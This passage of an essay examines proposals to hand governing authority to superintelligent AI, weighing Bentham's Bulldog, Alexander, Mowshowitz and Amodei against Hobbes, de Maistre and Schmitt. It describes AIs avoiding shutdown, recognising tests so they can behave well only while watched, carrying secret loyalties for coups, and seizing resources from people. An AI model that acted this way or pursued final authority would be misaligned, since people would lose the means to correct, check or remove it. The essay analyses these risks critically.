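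Bentham's Bulldog adds that nearly every past society tortured people, fought unnecessary wars or oppressed some group for irrelevant reasons, so it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no grave moral mistake. Future mistakes could be much larger, since most minds that ever exist may be digital and people may not care how these minds are treated. Bentham's Bulldog therefore wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions and to revise their own values as they learn more about ethics.

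The essay's pessimism is mild. It describes people as mostly thoughtless, like those who have never wondered how much wild animals suffer, and not especially dangerous to one another. The nearest earlier argument is de Maistre's case for letting the pope judge kings, since de Maistre also wanted a judge free of the passions that mislead other rulers.

The essay sets conditions for the handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not hiding their motives. The AIs should be good at philosophy, reasonably consistent and willing to change their minds, and they should have done well in less important work, such as running a company. People might also keep control of the solar system and leave the rest of the universe to the AIs.

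Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that handover would disenfranchise people by noting that voters already hand power to representatives. But voters can dismiss their representatives at the next election, and an AI with final authority would never face one. The essay also suggests giving political rights to digital minds, which would eventually outnumber and outvote people. Digital minds are easy to copy, however, so this could be less democratic than it sounds. If there were eight billion human voters, a company that could run nine billion copies of one AI would win every election.

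AI Futures' *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, begins with distrust of the people who build AI. It warns that the present race could end in human extinction. Even if a company aligned its AIs, meaning that they reliably had the goals it intended, a tiny group or a single person might control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. In the future it proposes, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and each side can destroy the other's computing power if it cheats. Superintelligence arrives only in 2040, and people hand control to the AIs once they are certain the AIs are aligned.

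For most of this scenario, rivals watch one another and none can safely seize everything, which is the remedy Spinoza and Locke recommended. Then the world gives up those checks in favour of an authority that is meant to need none. The justification is that people would by then have worked with human-level AIs for many years and would know whether to trust them. That is better evidence than anyone has had about a king. But it comes from AIs that somebody could correct or switch off, and an AI with nobody above it may behave differently, as Spinoza thought people do.

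Much of the autumn's argument concerned *Against Against Handover*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) reports that Alexander describes several forms handover might take and seems to favour the fifth, which he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity", and he suggests asking it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

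Alexander treats the state as a provider of services. On that view, people who got better courts, roads and hospitals from an AI would lose little by having no say in how it ran them, much as most people do not mind having no vote in the company that supplies their electricity. His case does not depend on people being wicked, because a perfect AI would provide better services than even kind and honest people could.

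Hobbes also judged government by what it does for people, but he asked them to accept a bad sovereign because anarchy would be worse, while Alexander asks them to accept only a very good one. Alexander's argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether anybody could know that an AI was fully aligned. If they could, the main remaining objection would be that people value running their own affairs even when someone else would do it better.

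### The case against it

Teslo objects to giving an AI the final say. She asks what democracy would mean if an AI decided humanity's direction, and when most of humanity would have consented to this. She also doubts that anyone could show that such an AI was benevolent.

Her essay contains a purer example of Hobbes's reasoning than any of the formal proposals. An employee of a large AI company told her that rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but he could see no other once superintelligence existed, and it was much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die. Hobbes's subjects accept an unlimited ruler for the same reason. Both arguments work only if there is no third possibility, and the employee ruled out the obvious one by assuming that nobody could stop the development of superintelligence.

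Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objects to giving an AI the final say, even as an ideal. He argues that every person, group or AI is a coalition of competing wills, so no complex mind can be perfectly aligned even with itself. People's interests also conflict, and no settlement lets everyone win, so "a permanent peace means permanent losers" who would be right to reject it. He concludes that nobody could trust any single force with authority over all these wills. In his view, everyone who seeks power puts their own interests first, whatever they say about other people's.

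Niebuhr thought much the same about anyone who holds power. Zhou has a good reply to anyone who promises an AI that would serve everybody equally, but an AI with some inner conflicts might still govern better than people do, just as a king with mixed motives might govern better than Nero. Zhou also says that conflict between wills is often productive, but Hobbes would ask what keeps it from turning into war.

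Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, dislikes handover but thinks every known alternative for living with superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in charge by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned AIs ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a limit on how fast AI improves, and that Barak does not know a good way to set one. He concludes that the only plan better than handover is not to build superintelligence.

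Hobbes similarly argued that mixed government collapses, leaving a choice between a sovereign and war. Mowshowitz can avoid Hobbes's conclusion because people could decline to build a superintelligence, whereas nobody can abolish dangerous neighbours. Enforcing a ban in every country with enough computers would still require some common power. That power could be much more limited than a sovereign, because inspectors who may visit data centres do not need the final say on anything else.

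### Amodei's rejection and Williams's doubts

On 25 November 2026 the argument reached Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that many people inside the company thought humanity should give some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills cited Amodei's remark in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would really want to turn decisions over to AI, and a 2024 essay in which he described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But Mills noted that Amodei expected people to want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

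Amodei replied the same day that it was absurd to think he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. He argued that even if a central authority could decide more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. His argument answers Alexander more directly than a warning about dangerous AI would, because it applies even to an AI that governs well.

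Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but distinguished it from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is clear for a single car but less clear if an AI allocates hospital beds, sets electricity prices and drafts the national budget, and ministers approve all of it without reading it. Each of these is a task, but an AI that did them all would be doing most of the governing.

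The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) observed that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, doubts the denial. He thinks that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have made much more explicit statements. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of people working on AI safety support handover, and says she thinks the share is higher inside the AI companies.

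Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Amodei's post matches Amodei's other public statements. The closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation describing a "utopia ruled by god in a box", and he doubts the company had fully approved the slide.

Most of the remarks Mills quotes fit Amodei's distinction between tasks and governance. The passage about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered it as one possibility, not a plan. Statements by his colleagues are better evidence about the company than about him.

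### A stronger state that people can still dismiss

Other writers want governments to use AI without obeying it. Samuel Hammond, an American policy analyst, argued in his essay series *AI and Leviathan* (2023) that AI would make surveillance cheap for governments and give private groups powers that governments could not match. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Hammond and Séb Krier, develops the argument using Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives only where state and society are both strong. It warns of both a "despotic Leviathan" that watches everybody and an "absent Leviathan" that has lost its authority to private groups equipped with AI.

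Bullock, Hammond and Krier recommend technical safeguards, institutions that combine AI with real human oversight, and rules that governments can revise as the technology changes. They agree with Hobbes that people need a state strong enough to protect them, but do not accept his claim that such a state must be beyond judgement.

Human oversight can easily become a formality. An official who has to review 480 automated decisions in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. If he rejects one, he must explain why he disagreed with a system that is usually right, but he doesn't have to explain an approval. To keep real authority, he would need more time, fewer cases, and a court where people could appeal his mistakes.

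### Would an AI be exempt from the premise?

Hobbes and Luther had to admit that rulers are as dangerous as anyone else. This objection might not apply to an AI, because the premise is about human beings. An AI need not envy anyone, enjoy flattery or have children to enrich. De Maistre's king was a fair judge of quarrels in which he had no stake, and an AI might have no stake in any. Han Fei's ideal ruler kept his likes and dislikes out of his decisions, and it might be easier to build an AI that does this than to find a person who does.

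This argument works better against the claim that people are sinful or greedy than against the claim about distrust. The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal afterwards. Such an AI could see people as a threat even without fearing death. People who cannot tell what its goal is have a reason to see it as a threat too, so both sides are in the same position as the two decent farmers who sat up at night with their guns.

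Flawed people would also choose the AI's goals, train it and declare it safe. Luther thought that people with a corrupt will are good at excusing themselves, and a company that had spent billions on an AI would have a strong motive to conclude that it was trustworthy.

The builders might also be dishonest. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal only to him. Someone could also train AIs to have secret loyalties that tests did not reveal, and those AIs might pass them on to successors they helped to build. An AI with a secret loyalty could rule for years while everyone praised its impartiality, but the real sovereign would be a human being, to whom the pessimistic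 premise fully applies.

Bentham's Bulldog suggests two safeguards against this. An international project could build the AIs, or people could hand over power only to a group of different AIs that had to reach a consensus. Requiring consensus is the kind of check Spinoza wanted, but it helps less if the AIs share the same faults. If each of three AIs has a 10% chance of being secretly disloyal, and their faults are independent, the chance that all three are disloyal is 0.1%. That chance could be as high as 10% if all three learned from the same data or from the same disloyal earlier AI.

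A test can expose misconduct by an AI, as the UK AI Security Institute's October 2026 findings showed. But tests are useful only if an AI behaves the same way when the stakes are real. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate AIs would abuse absolute power. A test that catches nine of the ten and passes all the others leaves 91 candidates, one of them dangerous. But if dangerous AIs can recognise the test and behave well during it, all 100 pass, and people feel safer even though the chance of choosing a dangerous AI is still 10%.

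### A ruler that does not need its subjects' taxes

Hobbes might reply that even a selfish ruler takes care of its subjects, because it depends on what they produce. A November 2025 economics paper applied Mancur Olson's version of this argument to superintelligence (for Olson's model, see "Which is more dangerous, weak government or unchecked government?"). Olson's settled bandit protects people because he lives on their taxes, so the argument applies to an AI only if it would need human workers.

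In the earlier example, a selfish king who taxed his country at 50% collected 25 units of wealth a year. Suppose an AI rules the same country and can either tax the people or use the land and electricity for its own machines. If the machines would produce 20 units a year, the AI does better to leave the people where they are and tax them. If the machines would produce 40, the AI gets 15 more units a year by taking everything than by taxing. A king never had this choice, because only his subjects could farm the land.

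Even a highly productive AI might gain by trading with people, as a surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him. But trade protects people only while someone enforces their property rights. The surgeon cannot lawfully take her secretary's house, but an AI sovereign could, and nobody could enforce the secretary's rights against it.

Supporters of handover would give power only to an AI that really cares about people, and none of this applies to such an AI. Olson's model shows the risk if they misjudge the AI. Selfishness made human kings somewhat less dangerous because they needed living subjects to tax, but a selfish AI might not have that reason for restraint.

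### Analysis: Hobbes, de Maistre and Schmitt applied to an AI

Hobbes, de Maistre and Schmitt wrote about states with human rulers, so applying their arguments to a machine is a matter of inference.

Hobbes's subjects have two protections that do not depend on the sovereign's character. They can kill him, and they can stop obeying him once he no longer protects them. Suppose a ruler needs at least 60 of 100 essential posts filled, such as those of soldiers and tax collectors. If people hold all the posts and 41 of the 100 people quit, he falls. But if machines fill 80 of the posts, all 20 remaining people can quit and he stays in power. Jean Hampton's reply to Hobbes, that a sovereign rules only as long as enough subjects let him, would no longer hold.

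An AI that ran on thousands of computers in different countries would not be vulnerable in the way that even the strongest person is when asleep. Hobbes considers a ruler whom nobody could overpower in chapter 31 of *Leviathan*. He says that God rules by right of irresistible power, and that if any man had possessed such power, there would have been no reason why he should not have ruled at his own discretion. Subjects of such a ruler have no bargain to appeal to, because the ruler never needed their agreement.

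These protections would disappear gradually. As long as people operate the power stations and repair the machines, they can refuse to work for an AI, so handing over power is safer while the AI still depends on people than after it has learned to manage alone. The conditions that Bentham's Bulldog sets would delay handover until AIs were vastly more capable than people. By then, supporters of the handover would know much more about the AI's character, but people would have lost most of their means of resisting it.

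Under de Maistre's judgment without appeal, subjects may still know that the ruler is wrong. For example, villagers who saw the highest court give a field to the wrong brother can remember the mistake when the king appoints the next judge. The subjects of a superintelligence might be free to complain but unable to tell whether a decision was wrong. A legal right of appeal would not help them much, since no human judge could assess the decision either.

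This difficulty is smaller when results are easy to check. A patient who cannot follow a surgeon's reasoning can still tell whether he can walk afterwards. Political decisions are often harder to check because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If an AI closed a port and said that this had prevented a war, people would have to trust that the war would otherwise have happened. De Maistre explained every massacre as part of a divine plan that people were too limited to understand. Defenders of an AI sovereign could explain any hardship the same way, and might sometimes be right.

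Schmitt's sovereign was the person who decided whether an emergency existed. In a handover, the corresponding decision is whether the AI is fit to rule. Alexander wants people to determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is aligned, but he needs to say whose satisfaction counts. The company's engineers, a president and voters in a referendum could each decide differently. Schmitt argued that no rule written in advance can settle such a question. The conditions in the handover proposals support him up to a point, because someone has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough, or whether an AI's values are open to change in the right way.

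A law could still specify who makes the decision and what they must publish first. It could also require several bodies to agree, as constitutions do for other grave matters. But it could not easily allow the decision to be reversed, because the AI does not have the final say if a parliament can take the power back after a bad year. If parliament cannot take it back, the people who certified the AI have bound everyone after them, and nobody will be able to hold them to account for it.
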